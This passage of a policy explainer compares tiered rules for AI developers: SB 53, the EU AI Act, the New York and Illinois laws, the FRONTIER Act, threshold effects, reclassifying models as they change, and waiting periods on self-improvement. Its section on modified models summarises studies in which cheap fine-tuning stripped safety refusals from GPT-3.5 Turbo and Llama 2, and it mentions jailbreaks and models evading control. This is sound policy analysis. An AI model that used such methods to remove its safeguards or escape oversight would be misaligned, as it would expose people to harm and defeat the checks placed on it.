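| Triage classifier | No duties | Tier 3, if medicine counts as a high-consequence field | 1: audit before use |
| Open-weight model with hacking skill | No duties | Tier 3, for capability | 1: audit before use |
| Closed frontier model | Heavy duties | Tier 3, for capability and autonomy | 3: formal proof of safety |
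| Small agent that pays bills | No duties | Tier 3, for autonomy | 1: audit before use |

The rules give the same results for the summariser, which is harmless in every respect, and the frontier model, which is strong in almost every respect, but different results for the three systems that are dangerous in just one way. SB 53 does not cover any of the three. Toh and Jain's rule puts them all in the top tier, so a hospital's classifier is subject to the same access limits as a frontier model. The count puts them all in Tier 1, although a model that helps thousands of strangers attack computer networks could do far more harm than an agent with one company's bank account.

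The triage classifier's tier also depends on whether Toh and Jain's list of high-consequence fields is meant to be complete. The list includes biological design, critical infrastructure, defence, aviation, financial markets and mass communication, but not medicine. If it is complete, the classifier drops from Tier 3 to Tier 1.

Some of the disagreement comes from what the rules measure, not from how they combine the measurements. SB 53 does not measure hacking skill, so no combination of compute and revenue could identify the start-up's model. If California changed its "and" to "or", the law would still miss that model, and it would place heavy duties on the phone maker because of the company's revenue. Even when the measurements stay the same, how they are combined matters. If Toh and Jain used the lowest score instead of the highest, even the frontier model would fall to Tier 1, because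 it isn't made for any particular high-consequence field.

The highest-score rule seems the best default for systems that are dangerous in only one way, because one serious danger is enough to cause serious harm. It works well only if the duties fit the danger that put the system in its tier. The agent that pays bills needs a spending limit, and the open-weight model needs a decision before release on whether to withhold it.

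### Duties that accumulate

In most tiered proposals, each tier keeps the duties of the tier below and adds more. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint written while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, proposed three such tiers for general-purpose AI. More than 400 providers of generative AI systems would have had a few duties, about 14 providers of general-purpose models would have had more, and roughly ten providers of cutting-edge models would have had all of them.

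Typical duties, roughly from lightest to heaviest, are these:

| Duty | What the developer must do | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish basic facts about a model and its intended uses | Buyers and officials know what exists |
| Incident reports | Tell officials within hours or days of a serious failure | Others can protect themselves |
| Registration | File its owners and contacts before operating | Officials know whom to call |
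| Risk framework | Write, publish and follow a plan for finding and limiting serious dangers | Officials can hold the company to its plan |
| Compliance audit | Pay an independent firm to check that it follows the plan | Someone may notice broken promises |
| Adequacy assessment | Have independent experts judge whether the plan is good enough | Someone may notice a weak plan that the company follows perfectly |
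| Licence | Get official approval before training or release | Officials can stop a dangerous system before it does harm |
| Prohibition | Not build it, or not use it for the banned purpose | Nobody has to rely on safeguards |

When each tier keeps the duties of the tiers below it, sorting errors do less damage. If officials place a system one tier too low, its developer still has all the duties of that lower tier. This arrangement also lets a growing company build on the work it has already done.

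A single set of tiers works less well when the duties address different dangers. A hospital's classifier needs testing on real patients, and a coding agent needs protection against theft of its weights, but either duty would be pointless for the other system. Because neither set of duties includes the other, a regime that covers both systems needs two sets of tiers, as the EU has.

### The EU AI Act

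One set of tiers in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts systems by use. The top tier covers banned practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified bad treatment. The second covers high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, emergency triage and safety components of critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The third tier mainly requires transparency. For example, chatbot users must be able to know they are talking to a machine. The Act imposes almost no duties on other systems.

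The other set of tiers covers general-purpose models. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These additional duties apply to open-source models too.

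A model can enter the systemic-risk tier in two ways. If its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it belongs there, and the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission after crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months.

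So compute creates only a presumption, which officials can correct in either direction. That makes the EU's trigger more suitable than SB 53's when efficient developers can build very capable models with little compute. But the correction has a limit. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) points out that the Act defines the relevant capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the *most advanced* general-purpose models. The start-up's open-weight model falls 10% short of the 10^25 threshold and matches the most advanced models only at hacking. The Commission could try to designate it, but the start-up would have a reasonable argument that its model is not among the most advanced. The start-up also has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission might not learn of the model until its weights were public.

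Hacker and colleagues object more generally that the Act defines systemic risk by the abilities of single models, while finance researchers study how it arises from connections between institutions. A compute threshold can miss a small system embedded in critical infrastructure and cover a huge model that hardly anyone uses. The Act's use-based tiers partly cover this gap, since a safety component of a power grid is high-risk whatever its size. They don't resolve a harder case, in which many employers and lenders build on the same biased model and the same error can spread through all of them even if each company meets its own duties.

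The Act's bans took effect on February 2, 2025, and its duties for new general-purpose models on August 2, 2025. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission's power to fine model providers began in August 2026. The original text also set August 2026 as the start date for the rules on hiring, triage and the other listed high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027.

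### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws with the same trigger. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The act applies from January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with its own law on July 6, 2026.

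New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

In all three states, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering such things as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a risk framework, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send officials a summary of the dangers from using their models internally. Beyond this the laws differ:

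| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but the framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

The details come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to report an incident that could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

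Lawyers disagree about how much the differences between the state laws matter. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard, because frontier developers operate in every state. The second description is more accurate for sorting companies into tiers. A company that counts as large in California also counts as large in New York and Illinois, and it can satisfy all three laws by following the strictest version of each duty.

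But the shared definitions leave some large gaps. These laws cover "catastrophic risk", meaning a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If a person directs the cyberattack and the model only writes the code, none of these seems to apply, even though most criminals would probably use a model like GLM-5.3 this way.

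The duty to report incidents is narrow too. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death or injury. By then, a warning would be of little use to other companies.

Although the tiers are for developers, the duties apply to frontier models. As the laws are worded, a company could be a large frontier developer because of one huge model and still not have to report on a smaller one that is nearly as capable. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

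California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may become catastrophically dangerous, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Both considerations favour compute and revenue over capability tests, so the department may struggle to recommend a capability-based trigger that would cover small dangerous models.

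### The FRONTIER Act

A bill pending in Congress would create more tiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One of the sponsors, Scott Peters, argues for uniform national standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

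The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, each inside the one before:

| Tier | Trigger | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | A risk framework, registration and a yearly compliance audit |
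| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation, with reports at least every six months |

The federal bill's top tier goes further than Illinois law. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require. The assessor in the federal bill would also judge whether the framework is good enough to achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation. The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition isn't measurable, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a new model's benefits outweigh a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion-dollar disaster.

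The federal bill's combination of spending and revenue would classify some companies differently from SB 53. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion on AI over three years and earned $100 million in total would count as large under the bill but not in California. The reverse is true of a software company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI over three years. If the aim is to supervise the companies building the most powerful models, the bill classifies both correctly.

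It also closes two of the gaps in the state laws. Its list of catastrophic risks includes help with a cyber weapon, and it counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as an incident, even if no one is hurt.

The weakest part is the rule for updating the thresholds. At least every two years, a Commerce Department official would review them and set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account, but could only raise them. Keeping up with better algorithms would require lowering the compute threshold, which only Congress could do.

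### Cliffs at the edges of tiers

A tier that starts at a fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. These firms must set up a works council, share profits with their staff and follow a more demanding procedure for large redundancies. In a 2016 article in the *American Economic Review*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen examined French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found unusually many with just under 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. They estimated from the distribution of firm sizes that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

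The firms that stopped just short of 50 employees accounted for very little of the damage. Most of it came from larger firms, which hired fewer people because the laws made each worker more expensive. When wages don't fall to offset this, some of the people those firms would have hired stay unemployed. The three economists therefore estimate the total loss at about 3.4% of GDP if French wages are slow to fall, which is their assumption, but only 0.9% if wages are fully flexible. Some of the firms in the bulge may also have had more than 49 employees and reported fewer, in which case the threshold affected what firms reported more than it affected the economy.

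AI developers would lose much less by staying below a compute threshold than French firms lose by staying below 50 employees. A French firm that refuses to hire a fiftieth worker gives up everything that worker would have produced. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could train on 5% fewer tokens, finish at about 9.98 × 10^25, and have almost as good a model. We should therefore expect more bunching at compute thresholds than at 50 employees, as long as the duties cost enough to be worth avoiding. (Anthropic's many models below 10^26 are not good evidence of this, since the company wants a lower threshold.) The bunching would do little economic harm, but the threshold would also do little for safety, because a model just below it is about as dangerous as one just above it.

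Revenue is more expensive to hold down. Suppose the heavy duties start at $500 million in revenue and cost $5 million a year, and a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. A developer at $499 million would have to grow by about $25 million to cover the cost of the duties. Few AI companies would give up growth to avoid them, since many expect to pass $525 million within months.

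A fast-growing company can cause the opposite problem by reaching the size of the strict tier before the strict duties take effect, as Silicon Valley Bank did. A 2018 law raised the size at which American banks automatically faced the Federal Reserve's stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and in 2019 the Fed relaxed its rules for banks in between. Silicon Valley Bank then grew from $71 billion to $211 billion in two years. It failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

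The Fed's review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr and published that April, found that the bank would not have faced the Fed's own stress test until 2024, three years after it crossed $100 billion. Under the older rules it would also have had to hold more cash and easily sold assets, and by February 2023 it would have been about 17% short of the requirement. The lighter tier was only one cause, since the review blamed the bank's managers first and also blamed supervisors who noticed problems but didn't insist on repairs. Barr himself favoured stricter rules, and a stress test might not have helped much, because the Fed's scenarios in those years mostly assumed falling interest rates and the bank's losses came from rising ones. Even so, the rule was not working if a bank could triple in size and then wait three years for the test.

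AI companies can grow faster than that. Suppose a frontier developer earns $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027. Because SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, the company would not count as "large" until January 2028, even if it passed $500 million in February 2027.

### Softening the edges

Legislators can weaken a company's incentive to stay just below a threshold by dividing a large jump in duties into smaller steps. If the strict tier costs $10 million a year and begins at a single threshold, a company just below it saves $10 million a year by staying there. With five thresholds that each add $2 million, it saves only $2 million a year by staying below the next one, but legislators must then define and defend five thresholds. Some burdens can rise smoothly instead. New York will divide the cost of its new AI office among large developers in proportionate shares, and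 a law could similarly require companies to spend more on audits as they spend more on AI. Other duties, such as getting a licence before releasing a model, are harder to divide because they either apply to a company or don't.

Legislators can also add buffers, such as a grace period or an average over several years, so that one unusual month does not subject a company to new duties. The FRONTIER Act adds up revenue and spending over 36 months, with the totals checked every month, and gives a newly large developer 90 days to publish its framework. That is much shorter than the 17 months that could pass under Ball's draft statute, but it is still about as long as the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones in December 2026. Ninety days is reasonable for paperwork but too long for protecting a dangerous model's weights, so a law could make the duty to protect them start at once.

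A third option is to let officials move individual models into or out of a tier, as the European Commission can. Developers then gain less from bunching just below the threshold, since one that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP can't be sure of staying out of the tier. Officials can also excuse a large but harmless model. However, companies may not know their duties until after they have paid for the training, and lobbyists can try to influence the decisions.

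Officials may also not use their discretion. The 2018 banking law allowed the Fed to apply stricter standards to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but it chose a lighter approach for most of Silicon Valley Bank's growth. A power to designate AI models could go unused for the same reasons, because acting brings immediate complaints from a company and waiting usually doesn't. Legislators could make waiting harder by requiring officials to publish and explain a decision within a few weeks whenever a model below the threshold passes a named test of dangerous ability.

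## Moving systems between tiers as they change

A model's risk can rise above its tier as developers keep training it, users find new uses for it, and attackers learn to get around its safeguards. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports ideas from experts in government, industry, academia and civil society whom the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together to discuss tiers. One idea is to reclassify each system at defined points, from before training until after release. Developers would prepare the safeguards for each tier in advance.

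### One model from plan to retirement

Suppose a company plans to train Heron, an invented general-purpose model with 500 billion active parameters, on 100 trillion tokens. That takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to put Heron in the EU's systemic-risk tier and make it a frontier model under California law.

| Stage | What could change Heron's tier | Who mostly decides today |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A larger run, or extra training data on a dangerous subject | The developer |
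| In training | Test results that are better than the forecast | The developer |
| Used by staff | Access to the company's code and chips, or signs of deception | The developer |
| Released | A new jailbreak, a new group of attackers or better tools | The developer, though in the EU the Commission can step in |
| Fine-tuned by others | New abilities or missing safeguards | Whoever modifies it |
| Overtaken | A threshold that moves | Legislators or a regulator |
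| Retired | Theft or deletion of the weights | The developer, or nobody if the weights are public |

Before training, the developer can only forecast Heron's abilities from its compute, data and design. Caputo and colleagues would use the forecast to assign a preliminary tier and would have protections against theft in place from the start of training. They warn that forecasts are less reliable for reasoning models and for models that specialise in fields like biology.

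During pretraining, the developer tests saved copies of Heron, called checkpoints. A checkpoint can't show exactly what the finished model will do, but an unexpectedly strong result is a reason to add precautions early. The developer tests Heron again after pretraining, during post-training, and with its safeguards in place.

OpenAI has moved towards stricter checks at these stages. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Since November, OpenAI has also required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before its release. The first review matters because employees may give a model access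 to the company's own code and computers, which most customers cannot do.

Heron's tier can change after release even if nobody modifies the model. Suppose 200 people a year ask it for help with a serious attack and 1% of them get past its safeguards, so two get help. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works 30% of the time, 60 would get help, and a regulator that tested only Heron's abilities would miss the increase.

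A regime can recheck released models on fixed dates or after particular events. OpenAI does both under EU rules, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. At least every six months, it considers whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and it must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Open-weight models trail the frontier by only about three months, so the rechecks after particular events probably matter more than the six-monthly ones.

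Retesting every old model whenever someone invents a better technique would be expensive. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping models with similar compute and data, then testing one model from each group with the new technique. If 200 models fell into ten groups, evaluators would run ten sets of tests instead of 200. But nobody has established that models in a group respond alike, so the tests could miss an unusually responsive model.

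Retiring a system should end only some of its developer's duties. When Heron's developer stops offering it, customers can no longer misuse it, but someone could still steal the stored weights. The developer should have to protect the weights until it deletes them.

### Who should decide

Developers currently make most of these decisions. Caputo and colleagues accept that developers have the most technical expertise, but argue that the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable. They expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest around the best systems, which are also the most dangerous. Governments may also know more than a laboratory about which groups are planning attacks.

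One sensible arrangement lets developers move a model to a higher tier on their own but requires someone else's agreement to move it down. The Oxford group takes a similar approach to measurement errors, proposing a safety margin at the edge of each tier, with larger margins in higher tiers and a higher burden of proof for anyone who wants to shrink them.

Governments also need a way to act quickly. California's AB 1, a bill introduced on December 7, 2026, would let the state's Office of Emergency Services order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). With that power, officials could respond to a dangerous discovery before they decide which tier the model belongs in.

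### When someone else changes the model

Under EU law, a company that modifies a model it did not build takes on the duties of a model provider if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because that is hard to judge, the Commission offers a rule of thumb, which the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. Under that rule, the company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

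The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning falls below this level. A modifier that crosses it has duties only for its own modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The one-third test applies only to other companies. Heron still counts as the same model however much further training its own developer does, so the developer needs to update its reports when the model's abilities change.

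For Heron, one third is 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the compute that puts a newly trained model in the EU's systemic-risk tier. At the earlier figures of $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a modification of that size would cost about $139 million, so a company could spend $100 million modifying Heron and stay below the threshold.

The threshold is much lower if the modifier doesn't know Heron's training compute and can't estimate it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the modifier of a systemic-risk model then uses one third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24, which is one thirtieth of the real figure for Heron. Heron's developer could therefore spare its customers some duties by publishing Heron's training compute.

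The bigger difficulty is how much a customer can change for very little money. Fine-tuning Heron on 100 million tokens would take

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 3 × 10^20 FLOP

At the same prices, this costs about $420 and uses roughly 1/333,000 of the compute at which the customer would become a provider.

Removing safeguards can take even less compute. In 2023, Qi and colleagues spent under 20 cents fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, after which the model complied with nearly any harmful request. The same year, Lermen and colleagues used one graphics chip and less than $200 to train the largest Llama 2 chat model to stop refusing. It then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two sets of tests and did about as well as before on general benchmarks. Developers have had three years to improve their safeguards since then, but these experiments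 show why compute is the wrong measure here. The models already had the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests, so fine-tuning only had to stop them from refusing.

A lawyer could argue that removing the safeguards from a systemic-risk model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute the change takes. The argument seems right to the extent that the one-third compute threshold is only a rule of thumb. But the Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and gives the one-third test as the condition, so few companies that fine-tune with little compute will expect to be covered.

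It would be better to test what changed. For a closed model, the original developer usually runs the fine-tuning service, so it could automatically check each customer's version for dangerous answers before switching it on. The customer wouldn't need to become a provider, and an ordinary business that trained Heron on its product manuals might not notice the check. This doesn't work if customers have the weights and can fine-tune the model on their own computers.

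### Why nobody can move a published model up a tier

Suppose Heron's developer publishes the weights, 50,000 people download them, and six months later someone discovers that Heron can help a novice make a biological weapon. A regulator can move Heron to the strictest tier, but the developer can't add a filter to the downloaded copies, check who is using them or switch them off. Even if 99% of those people deleted their copies, 500 would remain, and each owner could make more.

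Officials could still ask websites to stop hosting the files, and require cloud companies that run Heron for customers to check who those customers are. These measures would deter casual users, but not a determined group that already has a copy.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests before release missed a dangerous ability, which then does $10 million of damage a month. If the model is closed, its developer finds and fixes the problem after two months, so the expected damage is $2 million. If the model is open, the damage continues for three years until defences catch up, and the expected damage is $36 million. The same test results can therefore justify a closed release but not an open one.

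An open-weight model therefore needs its strictest classification before release. Evaluators should test the version an attacker would make, with the refusals removed, additional training on dangerous subjects and the best available tools. They should also leave a margin for techniques not yet invented. Caputo and colleagues conclude that when attackers can remove safeguards, which they considered the normal case in 2025, extremely capable systems may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever safeguards their developers apply. Developers should not deploy those systems, they argue, unless they can make the safeguards much stronger.

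A developer could offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights several months later. The developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again once the weights are public. Researchers and small companies would have to wait for a model they could study and run themselves, and the delay would achieve little if a competitor published an equally capable model in the meantime.

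### Thresholds that move

A model's tier can also change when legislators change the threshold. California's AB 1, introduced only 11 months after SB 53 took effect, would lower that law's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). A regulator can often act faster, provided the law lets it both raise and lower the threshold, which the federal FRONTIER Act would not.

Indexing the threshold would avoid a new decision each time. A law could, for example, cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The threshold would then rise automatically as the largest run grew.

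To compare this with a fixed threshold, suppose the largest run today uses 10^27 FLOP and an ordinary AI company's largest run uses 10^25. As before, each year runs grow 4.3-fold and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three.

| Years from now | Indexed threshold | Compute needed to match Heron | Ordinary company's largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
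| 1 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 8.0 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^26 |

Under the indexed rule, Heron leaves the strict tier after about nine months, although it is as capable as before. Within two years, the ordinary company can build something as capable as Heron without coming near the threshold. If the threshold stays at 10^26, Heron remains in the strict tier, but the ordinary company and many others join it there after about 19 months.

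The better rule depends on whether defenders can catch up with the danger, as in the dispute over 10^25, and one model may pose some dangers that fade and others that don't. Suppose Heron can find flaws in widely used software, most of which defenders repair within two years, and can also teach a novice to make a dangerous virus. The indexed rule releases Heron from its duties even though the virus is as dangerous as ever. The fixed rule keeps Heron covered, but it also covers an ordinary company whose model was trained without dangerous biology data and can find only flaws that defenders have already repaired.

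Using different rules for entering and leaving the tier could reduce this problem. The threshold for new models could rise with the frontier, but a model already in the tier would leave only when its developer showed that its known dangers had faded. This wouldn't be very expensive. If five developers each added four models a year and none ever left, the tier would have 60 models after three years. Supervising them at $200,000 each would cost $12 million a year. New models that match Heron's dangerous abilities with less compute would still fall below the threshold, so the regime would also need capability tests for them.

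Indexing also has two practical weaknesses. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the regulator may not know the size of the largest run. And if one company trained a model with ten times as much compute as any before it, the threshold would rise tenfold and might exempt all its competitors, even though their models hadn't changed.

A *sunset clause* makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to revisit an old threshold, but they may fail to agree on a new one. The federal assault weapons ban that Congress passed in 1994, for example, lapsed ten years later. A deadlocked legislature could likewise let AI rules expire just as models became more dangerous.

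It might be safer for only the number in a compute threshold to expire. For example, a law could lower the threshold by a factor of three each year unless the regulator publishes reasons to keep or raise it. If officials did nothing, the threshold would roughly keep up with better algorithms. It would also cover more and more harmless models, but their developers would have a strong reason to ask for a change, whereas people endangered by an outdated threshold usually don't know to complain.

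### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

A model's permissions can also depend on its age. Under a *waiting period*, a developer may test a new model and sell access to it straight away, but may not use it to develop more capable AI for a set number of days. The model then moves automatically to a tier with more permissions.

Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He was responding to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

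His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), outlines a law with five elements. Besides embedded evaluators, it would require risk assessments and outside testing, pace the frontier of AI, and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human involvement or understanding. The speed limit would be a waiting period for frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. He suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could increase substantially.

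Anthropic has adopted a shorter period as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable.

A waiting period of 14 days delays the next model by less than 14 days, because the company can keep working with its older models. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, and the waiting period is *w* days. As long as the project takes longer than the waiting period, the delay is

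*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, waiting 14 days to use it for research delays progress by seven days, and waiting 90 days delays it by 45. If the model speeds up research by only 10%, the 14-day wait causes a delay of little more than one day. If it makes research ten times as fast, the delay is nearly 13 days. A waiting period therefore slows research only slightly when each model is slightly more useful than the last, but much more when a new model would speed it up sharply. The wait also gives evaluators some time to find a fault in the new model before it has helped to design its successor.

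The AI Futures Project has made more detailed estimates. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the median delays from its model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days for every developer | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

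These estimates are very uncertain. The figures for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The figures for 14 days assume that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic postponed a pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continued. In the same model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

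Lifland considers the waiting period promising but much too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter than that. Häggström (2026) is more critical in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that AI will be beyond human control after six more generations of Claude. He calculates that the 14-day waits would gain only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. By the formula above, they would gain 42 days if each model doubled the speed of research. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

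Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. When Anthropic called for a pause in June 2026, days after confidentially filing to go public, Scientific American reported that sceptics saw such announcements as a way to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while the company kept racing towards it. A voluntary wait that may delay each model by only a week is weak evidence against that view. A law would test everyone's intentions better, because it would bind even companies that found it inconvenient.

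### California's SB 27

State senator Josh Becker introduced such a bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. Its main limits would apply to "very large frontier developers". *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer is in this tier if it has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay.

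From April 1, 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing power that these developers could use for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also impose a deployment lag, similar to Amodei's waiting period. For a set time after a frontier model's weights last changed, the developer could only train it, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the lag.

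The lag starts again whenever the weights change. If the lag were 60 days and a developer updated its best model every 30 days, the latest version would never be old enough to help with research. The developer would have to set aside a copy and leave it unchanged for 60 days.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the bill's caps every quarter. From July 2027, the office could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of computing power for safety work. Developers covered by the bill would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power.

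The bill's sponsors include California's attorney general and two AI safety groups. Mowshowitz supports it because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, because he would have feared that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the sponsors, think the bill might gain a year or so, "quite optimistically". They like the combination of a cap and a lag because the cap would slow progress immediately, while the lag would matter most once AI could do the research by itself.

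They also point out serious weaknesses, the worst of which, in their view, is that neither limit covers models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. They think a new model just below this threshold could probably do better research than the larger but older models that a lag of several months would allow. That would require very fast progress in algorithms. At a threefold yearly improvement, a new model just below 10^25 would match a six-month-old model trained with only about 1.7 × 10^25. But if progress is much faster, or speeds up as AI does more of the research, they are right that companies could use small models to avoid the lag. Applying the limits to small models used in frontier research would solve the problem without affecting companies that make small models for other purposes.

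The cap has a different fault, because it limits the share of a company's chips that can be used for research, not the number. Suppose the state sets the cap at 40% and a company has a million chips, so it can use 400,000 for research. If the company buys another 500,000 chips to serve customers, its research limit rises to 600,000. The cap would therefore be loosest for companies with the most customers. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a well-known pseudonymous OpenAI employee, supports other parts of the bill but worries about fractional caps.

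Lifland and colleagues add that each company could choose how to measure its computing power, and that nobody would have to verify the reports independently until October 2028, 18 months after the cap began. A large developer might also let start-ups do AI research with its newest models and then get the results.

Timing may be the hardest problem. April 2027 is less than four months after the bill's introduction, yet one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thinks AI is as likely as not to match the best human AI researchers by May 2027. Federal law could also be an obstacle. Newsweek reports that a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei opposes such a broad override and wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can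 exceed.

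## When capability comes from outside the model

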